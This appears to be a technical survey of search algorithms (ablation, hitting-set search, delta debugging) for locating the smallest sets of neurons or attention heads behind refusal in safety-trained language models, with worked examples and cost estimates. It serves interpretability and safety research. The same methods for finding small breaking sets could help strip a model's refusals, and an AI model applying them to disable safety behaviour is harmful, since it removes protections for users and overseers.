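# Search algorithms for finding the smallest set of model components responsible for safety behaviour

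## What is being searched for, and how a candidate set is tested

Safety-trained language models refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained models, want to know which parts of a model produce these refusals, and several report that the parts are few. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched ten models that accept both text and images. They found an average of 88 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total, whose removal lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out prompts of the same kind.

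To search for the components responsible for a model's refusals, a researcher chooses the kind of component to look for, a way of switching components off, and a check on whether the altered model still refuses. Four families of algorithm can propose sets of components, which the check then accepts or rejects. Delta debugging and spectrum-based fault localization come from software engineering, where programmers use them to find the code behind a failure. Ablation searches remove components and measure how the behaviour changes. Activation patching exchanges internal values between two runs of the same model. The four return different kinds of answer because they differ in what they search over and what counts as passing.

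### Components

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token position, a long list of numbers called the residual stream runs from the first layer to the last. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it as a shared communication channel, where each part of the model takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Later layers can therefore use anything that earlier layers have added.

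Two kinds of component add to the stream: attention heads and neurons. An attention head moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much weight to give each earlier token and adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens. A neuron, which is part of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, works on one position at a time. It computes a single number from the stream, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. A head can therefore pick out the word "bomb" in a sentence, while a neuron can only transform information that has already reached its own position. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) bases its account of refusal in six chat models on this difference. In that account, some heads respond to the harmful word, and neurons and later heads turn the signal into a refusal.

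The same additive structure turns a set of heads or neurons into a set of weights. In any one layer,

- the attention heads together add W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + …, where z is the information a head has gathered and W is the block of output weights belonging to that head;
- the neurons together add a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …, where a is a neuron's activation and w is its own column of output weights.

Each neuron also has a row of input weights, which determine its activation. Setting the column w to zero has the same effect on every prompt as setting the neuron's activation to zero, and the same is true of a head and its block W. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model based on the design of GPT-2 small. Each neuron in that model has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, so ten neurons have 15,360 weights. Any set of neurons or heads can be described as a set of weights, but the weights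 returned by a search over single weights may not form any whole neuron or head.

A component is any unit that a search may keep or remove, such as a weight, a neuron, a head or a whole layer. The choice of unit affects the result. Li and Subramani searched five models for the components behind six tasks unrelated to safety, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. When the units were heads and whole MLP blocks, a median of 88.6% of the components that mattered on a given example belonged to the set that recurred in at least half the examples. But with one of their two scoring methods, removing a task's own set hurt that task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set. When the units were neurons, the recurring set covered only 3.9% of the components that mattered on a given example, but the gap between removing a task's own set and removing another's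 rose to 29.4 points. This is a reason to be suspicious of a short list of heads and layers found for refusal, since the model may well need those components for everything it does.

### Refusal, and three ways to measure it

Before safety training, a model has learned to continue text, whether harmful or not. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual techniques for changing that: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer people prefer; constitutional AI, which trains the model to follow written principles; and fine-tuning, or further training, on safety data. These techniques also affect tone, bias and much else, but nearly all the localization studies measure refusal because it is the easiest effect to score. Refusal tends to show in the first few words, it can be judged yes or no, and an experimenter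 can trigger or remove it by changing one word of the prompt.

Not all refusals are about safety, though. Models also decline requests that are incomplete or beyond their abilities, and sometimes they decline harmless ones by mistake. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used eleven sets of prompts covering such cases, and only some of the sets concerned safety.

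The measurement that takes the least compute requires only one pass through the model and no generated answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues took the first token of each of 17 stock refusal phrases and added up the probabilities the model gave to those tokens as the start of its reply. The result is a number between 0 and 1 that is sensitive enough to register the small effect of a single neuron, but it doesn't measure anything after the first token.

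Keyword matching searches the whole reply for phrases such as "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares this method with human verdicts on 200 replies from 32 models. A list of 31 phrases agreed with the human verdict on 77.5% of the replies. The replies it flagged as refusals nearly always were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 real ones, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language.

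The third option is a judge, a second language model that reads the prompt and assesses the reply. In the same comparison, a judge fine-tuned for this task agreed with the humans 90.0% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other (90.5%). Judges are also better at assessing replies whose wording doesn't match their content. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, note that models sometimes announce a refusal and then supply the answer, or do the reverse, so they had their judge decide whether the reply delivered what the user asked for. It matched the human label on 95 of 100 replies. A judge needs far more computation per reply than a keyword list, so a search will often use a simpler measurement for its thousands of intermediate checks and a judge at the end. The search's findings then depend on the simpler measurement, even though an ablation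 can remove stock refusal phrases without changing the model's decision to decline.

None of the three tests is good enough on harmful prompts alone. Joad and colleagues strengthened refusal by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, and each of the eleven vectors they used increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. A test on harmful prompts alone would have counted this as a success. Refusal can also fall because the whole model has stopped working, rather than because it has lost its refusal mechanism in particular. This happened when Li, Zhang and colleagues removed 500 directions from the residual stream of one of the vision-language models. Keyword-rated refusal fell by 27 points, but perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose by 1,083%.

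A sensible test therefore checks that the altered model both refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones. It also needs a threshold, because the measurements are rates and many searches need a yes-or-no result. The experimenter chooses the threshold, such as 80% or 95% of prompts, and changing it can change which components the search returns.

### Removing a component

To ablate a component is to take away its contribution while the rest of the model runs as usual. Something has to stand in the place of the missing output. Zero ablation writes zero. Mean ablation writes the component's average output over some reference set of prompts. (A further option, a value taken from a run on another prompt, leads into activation patching.)

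Zero ablation can remove more than the information a head carries. Suppose a head adds 9 to some coordinate of the stream on harmless prompts and 11 on harmful ones. The information about harm is in the difference of 2. Mean ablation writes 10 every time, which erases the difference but keeps the usual level. Zero ablation erases both. The later layers then receive a stream unlike any in training, and their output may have little to do with the head's function.

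Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing, and estimate how much of each an ablation contains. For each component, they searched for the constant that did the least damage when it replaced the component's output. No constant carries information about the prompt, so any extra damage from using zero or the mean must be spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small with a task unrelated to safety, choosing the right name to complete a sentence. For the median component, the best constant caused only 11.1% of the damage that zero caused, and 33.0% of the damage that the mean caused. The mean was therefore considerably better than zero, but most of its damage to the median component was still spoofing.

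For the reference set, Li, Zhang and colleagues averaged over harmless prompts only, so that ablating a neuron simulates its response to a safe prompt. Averaging over harmful prompts would leave much of the signal in place.

### Enough, or indispensable

To say that some components are "responsible" for refusal can mean that they are enough to produce it, or that the model cannot do without them. A *sufficient set* passes the test when everything outside it is removed. A *breaking set* makes the test fail when one removes it from the full model. These come apart with as few as two components. Let A and B be two heads, and consider a model in which either head can trigger refusal alone, next to a model in which refusal takes both:

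| Heads left in place | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | refuses | refuses |
| A only | refuses | complies |
| B only | refuses | complies |
| neither | complies | complies |

In the first model, {A} and {B} are each sufficient, so removing either head alone changes nothing, and the only breaking set is the pair. A researcher who looks for a smallest sufficient set will report one head, while a colleague who removes heads one at a time will report that no head matters, even though both have done their work correctly. In the second model, the only sufficient set is the pair, and each head is a breaking set by itself.

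A set is sufficient exactly when the set of all other components is not a breaking set, so one test can check for both. If the test is also monotone, meaning any set that contains a passing set also passes, then every breaking set shares at least one member with every sufficient set. Otherwise, removing the breaking set would leave a sufficient set intact, and the test would still pass.

Oskin measured both on the GPT-2-sized model, for ordinary next-word prediction. The units were neurons and single channels of attention heads, 46,080 in all, and components were removed only at the position where the model makes its prediction. In the median case, removing 13 well-chosen components changed the predicted word, and keeping only 8 was enough to produce the original word. Both figures come from heuristic searches, so smaller sets may exist. With no components kept, the model still produced the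 same word on 12% of predictions. Any set would have passed the test in those cases, so they had to be excluded. Searches for a sufficient set behind refusal need the same precaution, because a judge may well mistake the output of a model with most of its components removed for a refusal.

The choice between zero and the mean matters much more when testing whether a set of components is sufficient than when testing the effect of removing it. In a separate measurement, Oskin removed the components that contributed most to a prediction. The predicted word changed in 81% of cases with zero as the replacement, 74% with the mean and 75% with values from other inputs. When Oskin instead kept only those components and replaced the rest, the word survived in 33%, 5% and 3% of cases with the same three replacements. The gap is larger in the second test because it replaces nearly everything, while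 removing a few components leaves most of the model operating close to normally. Zero preserved the word most often because most of what the model adds at a position counts against the predicted word, and zeroing removes that effect. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports the opposite tendency for whole heads and MLP blocks, where zeroing irrelevant ones can disrupt later ones that matter, so a larger set is needed to keep the model performing well. Neither result concerns refusal, and together they give no basis for predicting which effect would be stronger there. A claim that a set is sufficient for refusal is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what replaced the other components.

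### Why it takes a search

Testing every set and keeping the smallest that passes is impractical because there are too many sets. (*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets out several grades of "smallest".) Each component is either in a set or out of it, so n components have 2ⁿ subsets. That is about 10³⁰¹ subsets for 1,000 heads, and a number with more than 300,000 digits for a million neurons.

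Restricting the size of the set still leaves too many candidate sets to test them all. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 heads out of 1,000. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, and testing every pair at one test per second would take almost 16,000 years. Published searches have involved numbers of similar size. Li and Subramani's models had between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Li, Zhang and colleagues, who also count attention outputs as neurons, started from about a million candidates.

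Even testing every neuron individually would have taken too much compute, since each causal test ran over 250 harmful prompts. The researchers first screened the neurons with a faster statistical comparison of activations on refused and answered prompts, which left 1,800 to 2,300 candidates per model. They then causally tested at most 500 of those in each round. Every practical method tests a tiny fraction of the possible sets and relies on an assumption about the rest, in this case that a neuron worth finding can be detected individually.

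### What people want the answer for

The most developed use is protecting refusal during fine-tuning. Companies and hobbyists routinely train finished models further on their own data, which tends to weaken refusal. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored every weight by how strongly a small change in it would affect the safety of the model's answers, multiplied by an estimate of how far the weight would move. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to classify news stories, updating only the lowest-scoring 10% of weights. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from 15.0% to 15.8%. It rose to 25.4% when they updated a random 10% of weights instead. The model learned the new task about equally well both ways.

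Freezing requires little precision in the localization. Qi and colleagues froze nine tenths of the model, and freezing a few million irrelevant weights did no harm they could measure. Leaving out a weight that matters would do harm. An auditor has nearly the opposite need. To confirm that a compressed or updated model still refuses by the same means as the original, the auditor wants a list short enough to inspect, and each irrelevant entry wastes effort.

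*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes experiments that copied weights from safety-trained models into counterparts without safety training. Copying the MLP weights carried over at least 2.7 times as much refusal of malicious prompts as copying the attention weights, and a block of layers in the middle of the network had the strongest effect. The paper argues that this kind of concentration helps explain why later fine-tuning can undo safety training so easily. The relevant measure of this fragility is the size of the smallest breaking set, because the smaller it is, the less it takes to lose the behaviour by accident. A small sufficient set does not show that the behaviour is fragile, since the model may have several other sufficient sets.

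## What "minimal" can mean, and how hard a minimal set is to find

A researcher who reports a minimal set of refusal neurons may mean that the set stops working if any one neuron is removed, or that no smaller set in the model would work. Checking the first claim takes one test per neuron in the set. Ruling out every smaller set can take more tests than anyone could run, and fast search algorithms don't do it.

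### Four grades of minimality

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan distinguish four grades of minimality for a sufficient set, meaning a set of components that passes the test on its own.

- A *quasi-minimal* set has at least one member whose removal makes it fail.
- A *1-minimal* set fails if it loses any single member.
- A *subset-minimal* set fails if it loses any combination of members, so none of its proper subsets is sufficient.
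- A *smallest* set has the fewest members of all sufficient sets.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham introduced the weakest grade of minimality in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) because they wanted a property that an algorithm could always find quickly.

A toy network of six nodes shows how the grades of minimality differ. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and it outputs the exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕) of the six node values. XOR gives 1 when an odd number of the values are 1, so two equal values cancel. Node v₁ has the value x₂, v₂ and v₃ both have the value x₁, v₄ and v₅ both have the value x₁ ⊕ x₂, and v₆ is always 0. In the full network, v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, so the output is x₂. Removing a node sets its value to 0. A set of nodes passes the test if the network still outputs x₂ for all four input combinations when every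 node outside the set is removed.

| Set | Output | After removals | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| all six nodes | x₂ | without v₁: 0 (fails); without v₆: x₂ (passes) | quasi-minimal |
| {v₁, v₂, v₃} | x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ = x₂ | without v₁: 0; without v₂ or v₃: x₁ ⊕ x₂ (all fail); without both v₂ and v₃: x₂ (passes) | 1-minimal |
| {v₂, v₄} | x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₂ | v₂ alone: x₁; v₄ alone: x₁ ⊕ x₂; neither: 0 (all fail) | subset-minimal |
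| {v₁} | x₂ | nothing left: 0 (fails) | smallest |

Hadad and colleagues give v₁ to v₅ as their example of a set that is only quasi-minimal, but it is also 1-minimal by their own definition. Removing v₁ leaves 0, and removing any of the other four leaves the one it cancels uncancelled.

Of the 64 possible sets of nodes, 16 are sufficient. All 16 are quasi-minimal, so that criterion rules out none of them, while 8 are 1-minimal, 5 are subset-minimal and 1 is smallest. The subset-minimal set {v₂, v₄} shares no nodes with the smallest set {v₁}, so two researchers could publish entirely different lists for this network and both be right that nothing on their list is superfluous.

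### What one pass of elimination guarantees

The obvious way to look for a minimal set is backward elimination. The search starts from the full model and removes components one at a time, putting each back if the test fails without it. On the XOR network, this removes only v₆, whatever the order, because removing any one of v₁ to v₅ changes the output. The search ends with five nodes, although one would be enough, and further passes change nothing.

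Adding nodes to a working set can break it. The set {v₁} passes, but {v₁, v₂} outputs x₁ ⊕ x₂ and fails. This can't happen on a monotone test, and Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass of backward elimination on such a test always ends at a subset-minimal set. To see why, let C be the set left at the end, and suppose that some proper subset S of C passes. Then some component c is in C but not in S.

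1. When the search reached c, the set it was working on, D, still contained all of C, because the search never adds anything new.
2. The search kept c, so D without c failed the test.
3. D without c contains S, which passes. On a monotone test D without c must therefore pass too, and this contradicts step 2.

Only step 3 needs monotonicity. In the XOR network, suppose S is {v₁} and c is v₂. When the search tried to remove v₂, the remaining nodes included v₁ but still failed, so there is no contradiction and the proof does not hold.

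Without monotonicity, a single pass may not reach a 1-minimal set. Suppose that head H triggers refusal, neuron N suppresses it, and neuron M blocks N. A pass that tests M first keeps it, because removing M would let N suppress refusal. The pass then removes N and keeps H, ending with {H, M}. A second pass would remove M, which no longer has anything to block. To guarantee a 1-minimal set, the search has to repeat passes until one removes nothing. (Delta debugging offers the same guarantee by a different method.) Real language models contain components that work against a behaviour, so a refusal test may not be monotone.

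The guarantees differ greatly in cost:

| Search | Guarantee | Most tests needed for n components | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| binary search | quasi-minimal | about log₂ n | 10 | 20 |
| one pass of elimination | subset-minimal, if the test is monotone | n | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| repeated passes | 1-minimal | n(n + 1)/2 | 500,500 | about 500 billion |

The test passes when no components are removed and fails when all of them are. If the components are in a fixed order, there must therefore be some k for which removing the first k passes and removing the first k + 1 fails. The binary search finds such a k by repeatedly testing the middle of the range and keeping the half with a pass at its lower end and a fail at its upper end. Once the first k components are removed, removing component k + 1 from the remaining set is known to make the test fail.

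When the binary search runs on the XOR network in the order v₁ to v₆, it stops after two tests and returns all six nodes. In the reverse order it also takes two tests, but returns {v₁, v₂, v₃}, which is smaller than the five-node set that full elimination produces. So when the test isn't monotone, the method with the stronger guarantee can return the larger set.

### Finding the smallest set through the breaking sets

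Even on a monotone test, elimination can stop at a subset-minimal set that is much larger than the smallest one. Hadad and colleagues get closer to the smallest set by using breaking sets, which are sets of components whose removal makes the test fail. On a monotone test, every sufficient set shares a member with every breaking set. The converse holds on any test. If a set failed the test, the components outside it would form a breaking set that shares no member with it, so a set that shares a member with every breaking set must be sufficient.

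A *hitting set* for a collection of sets shares at least one element with every set in the collection. On a monotone test, the sufficient sets are exactly the hitting sets of the breaking sets, so the smallest sufficient set is the smallest of these hitting sets. The same holds with the two kinds of set swapped, so the smallest breaking set is the smallest hitting set of the sufficient sets.

The algorithm built on this duality looks for small breaking sets first. It removes each component on its own, then each pair that doesn't contain a breaking set already found, then triples, and so on. After each round, a standard solver computes the smallest hitting set of the breaking sets found so far, and the algorithm tests it. For example, a model might refuse only if it has a detector D and at least one of two heads, A and B. Removing single components shows that {D} is a breaking set, so the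 smallest hitting set is {D}, which fails the test. Removing pairs adds the breaking set {A, B}. The smallest hitting sets are now {D, A} and {D, B}, and both pass. No sufficient set can be smaller, because it must include a member of each breaking set and the two don't overlap.

The same reasoning makes an unfinished run useful. Any sufficient set must contain at least one component from every breaking set found so far, so it can't be smaller than the smallest hitting set of those breaking sets. This gives a lower limit on the size of the smallest sufficient set, and elimination gives an upper limit. If the two limits are equal, the set found by elimination is provably a smallest one.

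All of this depends on monotonicity. In the XOR network, each of v₁ to v₅ is a breaking set by itself, so any hitting set must contain all five. The algorithm would report a lower bound of five, even though the true minimum is one.

Hadad and colleagues therefore describe a kind of test that is monotone by design. A set passes if the output stays close to the full model's for every input in some region, whatever values the removed components take, as long as inputs from the same region or a wider one could produce those values. When a component is added to the set, the value it computes is already among the replacements allowed in the smaller set's test, so adding it creates no new way to fail. The proof also assumes that values from different inputs can occur together. For example, if one input gives neuron A the value 3 and another gives neuron B the value 5, some input in the region must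 give both. This is a strong assumption, because neurons in a real network tend to vary together.

### Experiments on small vision networks

Proving that a set works for every input in a region requires a *verifier*, a program that computes limits on a network's output instead of sampling it. Hadad and colleagues used one on four vision networks with between 8 and 72 components. The tasks were recognising handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and steering a taxiing aircraft from runway images (TaxiNet).

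They ran one pass of backward elimination in two versions. In one, the test compared the circuit's output with the full model's on a batch of three images. In the other, the verifier had to prove that the two outputs stayed close for every image within a small distance of those three. Both versions replaced removed components with zero. Afterwards the verifier checked how many of the sampled circuits also stayed faithful throughout the same neighbourhood. These are the averages:

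| Network | Components | Size, sampled | Size, verified | Sampled circuits that stay faithful | Time, sampled | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

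On every network, more than half of the sampled circuits broke under image changes almost too small to see, and the circuits that held up needed only one to three more components on average. The sampled circuits mostly erred by leaving out components. On MNIST, the sampled circuit missed an average of 4.1 neurons that were in the verified circuit and included only 0.8 that were not. Three images are a very small sample, though, and a refusal study that tests each set on hundreds of prompts should leave out fewer components.

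A circuit's size also depends on how much variation it has to withstand. With a neighbourhood five times as wide, none of the sampled MNIST circuits stayed faithful, and the verified circuit grew to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. Even the sampled circuits varied in size with the output measure. They had 12.6 neurons when the correct digit's score had to stay within a tolerance, 5.2 when the correct digit only had to keep half its lead over the runner-up, and 25.6 when every digit's score had to stay within a limit. This fivefold difference, on the same network and with the same search, is a good reason to distrust any comparison of circuit sizes between papers that used different tests.

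The researchers also ran elimination with zero or mean ablation, then tested whether each circuit would survive replacements taken from nearby images. Between 33% and 63% did, depending on the network and the ablation. These figures exclude runs where the verifier timed out, which were 31% of the CIFAR-10 runs.

Hadad and colleagues tested the hitting-set algorithm on the MNIST network with 50 single images, looking for breaking sets of up to three neurons. No circuit from elimination was smaller than the lower limit on circuit size, and some matched it exactly, so those circuits were as small as possible if the test was monotone. Binary search was the fastest but returned larger circuits, and the hitting-set search was the slowest. In one run the algorithm returned an empty circuit because the test passed with every component removed, and the researchers excluded that run.

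The hitting-set search needed thousands of verifier calls per image even for 34 neurons. A model with 1,000 heads has about 167 million sets of up to three heads, and testing them all at one ordinary test per second would take more than five years. Verifiers also still work poorly on transformers. Nobody could run this procedure as it stands on a chat model's refusals. Testing only single heads and pairs would take about six days at the same speed and would give a lower limit on the size of the smallest set.

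### How hard the problem is in general

A cleverer algorithm might avoid all this work. Whether one can exist is a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how the work must grow as a problem gets larger. For an *NP-complete* problem, checking a proposed answer is quick, but no known algorithm always finds an answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

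Adolfi and colleagues classified dozens of circuit-finding problems for multilayer perceptrons, the networks in a transformer's MLP blocks. Deciding whether some set of at most u neurons reproduces the network's output on one given input is NP-complete. So is deciding whether removing at most u neurons can change that output. If the set has to work on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder, because even checking a proposed set requires ruling out failure on every input. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap helps explain why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail outside it, and the fragile vision circuits are consistent with that.

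Finding a small sufficient set stays hard even when the network is shallow, when its weights are small and when the set itself has to be small. Unless standard beliefs in complexity theory are wrong, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or arbitrarily close to it in percentage terms. The binary search does find a quasi-minimal set for one input quickly. For tests that aren't monotone, it is still unknown whether a fast algorithm can always find a subset-minimal set of any size.

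When the test is monotone, a subset-minimal set is easy to find, but the smallest set is still hard to find. For example, a network could have one neuron for each employee of a company and one for each of its committees. A committee neuron fires if any of its members' neurons fires, and the output fires only if every committee neuron does. All the connections are positive, so adding neurons never stops the output from firing, which makes the test monotone. The smallest sufficient set contains all the committee neurons and the fewest employees needed to include a member of every committee. Choosing those employees is the smallest-hitting-set problem, which is NP-complete. One pass of elimination would quickly find a group from which no employee can be removed, but that group might be far larger than necessary.

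*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020), by Sharma and Srivastava, proves a stronger result for circuits with feedback loops, a common model of biological neurons. Finding a subset-minimal sufficient set in these circuits is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The difficulty comes from the loops, which make it just as hard to work out whether the output neuron will ever fire. A researcher can see whether a language model refuses by running it and reading the reply, so this result gives little reason for pessimism about finding minimal sets for refusal.

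The results of Adolfi and colleagues are more relevant, but they concern the worst case: no fast algorithm succeeds on every network, including networks built to encode a hard puzzle like the one with the committees. Training isn't designed to produce such networks, and a trained model could well have a structure that makes its smallest refusal set easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this but say the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often give conflicting results and return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. That evidence seems fairly weak, since poor tests and poor search methods would produce the same conflicts even if the underlying problem were easy.

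The hardness results justify suspicion of the word "minimal" when it describes the output of a fast search. Conmy and colleagues published an automated method in 2023 that removes one part of a network at a time if the effect is small enough. Adolfi and colleagues point out that this method runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, though it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Unless a paper also gives a lower bound, the size of the set it reports is only an upper bound on the size of the smallest one.

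Some useful questions about a reported set can still be answered with a feasible amount of computation. One is whether its members can substitute for each other, so that the model keeps its behaviour after losing several of them. Adolfi and colleagues show that the computation needed to answer this grows steeply with the size of the set but only moderately with the size of the model. For a set of 15 heads, a researcher can test the removal of every possible combination in 32,767 tests, whether the model has 200 heads or 2,000.

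## Delta debugging: splitting the components into groups and testing each

Backward elimination removes components one at a time, so it needs at least a million tests for a model with a million neurons. Delta debugging removes them in groups and needs far fewer tests when large groups are irrelevant.

Programmers invented delta debugging to find which part of a long input makes a program crash. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes a crash of the Mozilla web browser after 95 user actions. Delta debugging cut the 95 actions to 3, and an 896-line web page to the one line that caused the crash. *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (Hildebrandt and Zeller, 2000) lists the three actions: opening the print dialog from the keyboard, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it.

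To apply delta debugging to a model, we search over components instead of parts of the input, and test for the behaviour of interest instead of a crash. In the debugging papers, a test fails if it reproduces the crash, but here a set of components passes if the model still shows the behaviour.

### The algorithm

The standard version, *ddmin* (minimizing delta debugging), takes a list of components and a test that the whole list passes. It starts by splitting the list into n = 2 groups.

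1. Split the current list into n groups of about equal size.
2. Test each group alone. If one passes, it becomes the new list. Return to step 1 with n = 2.
3. If none passes, test each complement, which is the current list without one of the groups. If a complement passes, drop the missing group for good and return to step 1 with n reduced by one, but never below 2.
4. If no complement passes either, double n and return to step 1. If the list has fewer than 2n components, make each component its own group.
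5. If the groups were already single components, stop and return the list.

A small group rarely passes when tested alone, but if it does, the search can remove most of the list at once. A complement is more likely to pass, but a pass removes fewer components. Doubling n makes the groups smaller and the complements larger, which improves the chance of a pass but slows the search.

Suppose that a behaviour depends on components 3 and 6 out of eight, and that any set containing both passes the test. The table leaves out repeated tests of the same set.

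| Current list | Groups | New tests | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 2 | {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} | both fail, so split further |
| 1 to 8 | 4 | {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8}, {3,4,5,6,7,8} | the last passes, so drop 1 and 2 |
| 3 to 8 | 3 | {3,4,7,8}, {3,4,5,6} | the second passes, so drop 7 and 8 |
| 3 to 6 | 2 | none | both halves have already failed, so split further |
| 3 to 6 | 4 | {3}, {4}, {5}, {6}, {4,5,6}, {3,5,6} | the last passes, so drop 4 |
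| 3, 5, 6 | 3 | {3,6} | it passes, so drop 5 |
| 3, 6 | 2 | none | {3} and {6} have already failed, so stop |

That makes 16 tests, twice as many as one pass of elimination would need. Working in groups doesn't pay on such a short list.

Hildebrandt and Zeller suggest a shortcut for monotone tests. Once a set has failed, all its subsets must fail too, so the search can skip them. In the example, this saves testing the four pairs and the four single components, leaving eight tests.

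### What ddmin guarantees, and what it costs

The set that ddmin returns is always 1-minimal, meaning that it fails the test if any single component is removed. This is because the search stops only when each group is a single component and every complement has failed, and those complements are exactly the sets with one component missing. The test does not have to be monotone for this to hold, but if it is, the set is also subset-minimal.

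The set that delta debugging finds need not be the smallest, and can depend on the order in which the components are listed. Suppose head A can produce a refusal alone, heads B and C can produce one together, and D does nothing. If the order is A, B, C, D, the first half can produce a refusal, and the search narrows it to {A}. If the order is B, C, A, D, the first half can also produce a refusal, but neither B nor C can do so alone, so the search ends with {B, C}. Lee, Riener and De Micheli (2022), in *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications*, note that a different random order can also produce a smaller result in a related search on logic circuits. Repeating the search in several different orders is therefore a quick check on a reported set.

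In the worst case, ddmin needs n² + 3n tests for a list of n components. This happens when no tested set passes until the groups are single components. Reaching that point and testing the single components takes 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2n tests, or about 4n. Each later round removes one component, on its last test, and these rounds add 2(n − 1) + 2(n − 2) + … + 2 = n² − n tests. The total is about twice the worst case for repeated passes of elimination, which give the same guarantee. In the best case, one component is enough and every set containing it passes, so the search keeps halving the list and needs at most 2 log₂ n tests.

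Real inputs fall between these extremes. Hildebrandt and Zeller fed random characters to Unix programs until they crashed, then minimized the input. For inputs of a million characters, the number of tests ranged from 24, in a search that ended with a single character, to 221,095. Another search cut a million characters to 2,122 in 494 tests, then took more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more. Once the search reaches single components, it has to try removing each one that is left, so a large final set takes many tests even when the search discards the rest of the list quickly.

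### Three assumptions

An older algorithm, by Zeller, in *Yesterday, My Program Worked. Today, It Does Not. Why?*, solves the example with components 3 and 6 in only seven tests. When both halves fail, it searches each half while keeping the other half in place. It finds component 3 with 5 to 8 still present, then component 6 with 1 to 4 present. To guarantee a minimal set, it needs three assumptions:

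- *Monotonicity*: any set that contains a passing set also passes.
- *Unambiguity*: if two sets pass, the components they share don't fail. Two separate sets therefore can't each produce the behaviour.
- *Consistency*: every set gives a definite result.

ddmin gives its guarantee without any of the three, but the result means less when they don't hold. Without monotonicity, a 1-minimal set may contain a much smaller set that passes, as in the XOR network.

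When unambiguity doesn't hold, ddmin returns one sufficient set without showing whether others exist. Hildebrandt and Zeller looked for others when they searched 31 compiler options for any that would prevent a crash. They counted a set of options as passing if the compiler ran normally. The search found one option in seven tests. They removed it from the list and searched again, finding a second option, also in seven tests. The remaining 29 options together didn't prevent the crash, so there were no more to find. A researcher could do the same with refusal by excluding the heads already found and checking whether the model still refuses without them.

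Inconsistency was the main practical problem with programs, because a program with random lines missing often won't compile. The equivalent for a language model is output that is neither a refusal nor an answer. ddmin treats an unclear result as a failed reduction and moves on to smaller groups, which preserves the guarantee but can require many tests.

### The cost of searching for refusal

To apply ddmin to a safety-trained model, a researcher lists its heads or neurons and ablates everything outside the set under test. The set passes if the model still refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones.

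Suppose that one test covers 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, and that generating and judging the 400 answers takes one minute. The cost then depends mostly on how many components the behaviour needs and how well the groups work:

| Case | 1,000 heads | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| one component is enough | 20 tests, 20 minutes | 40 tests, 40 minutes |
| 10 heads or 100 neurons needed, monotone test with the shortcut | about 150 tests, 2.5 hours | about 2,900 tests, 2 days |
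| worst case | about 1 million tests, 1.9 years | about 1 trillion tests, 1.9 million years |

The middle row is a simple estimate for a behaviour that needs k components. At most k groups contain one of these components, so each time the search halves those groups, it has at most 2k new groups to try removing. It does this about log₂(n/k) times. Getting down to k groups first takes roughly another 2k tests, so the total is about 2k(1 + log₂(n/k)).

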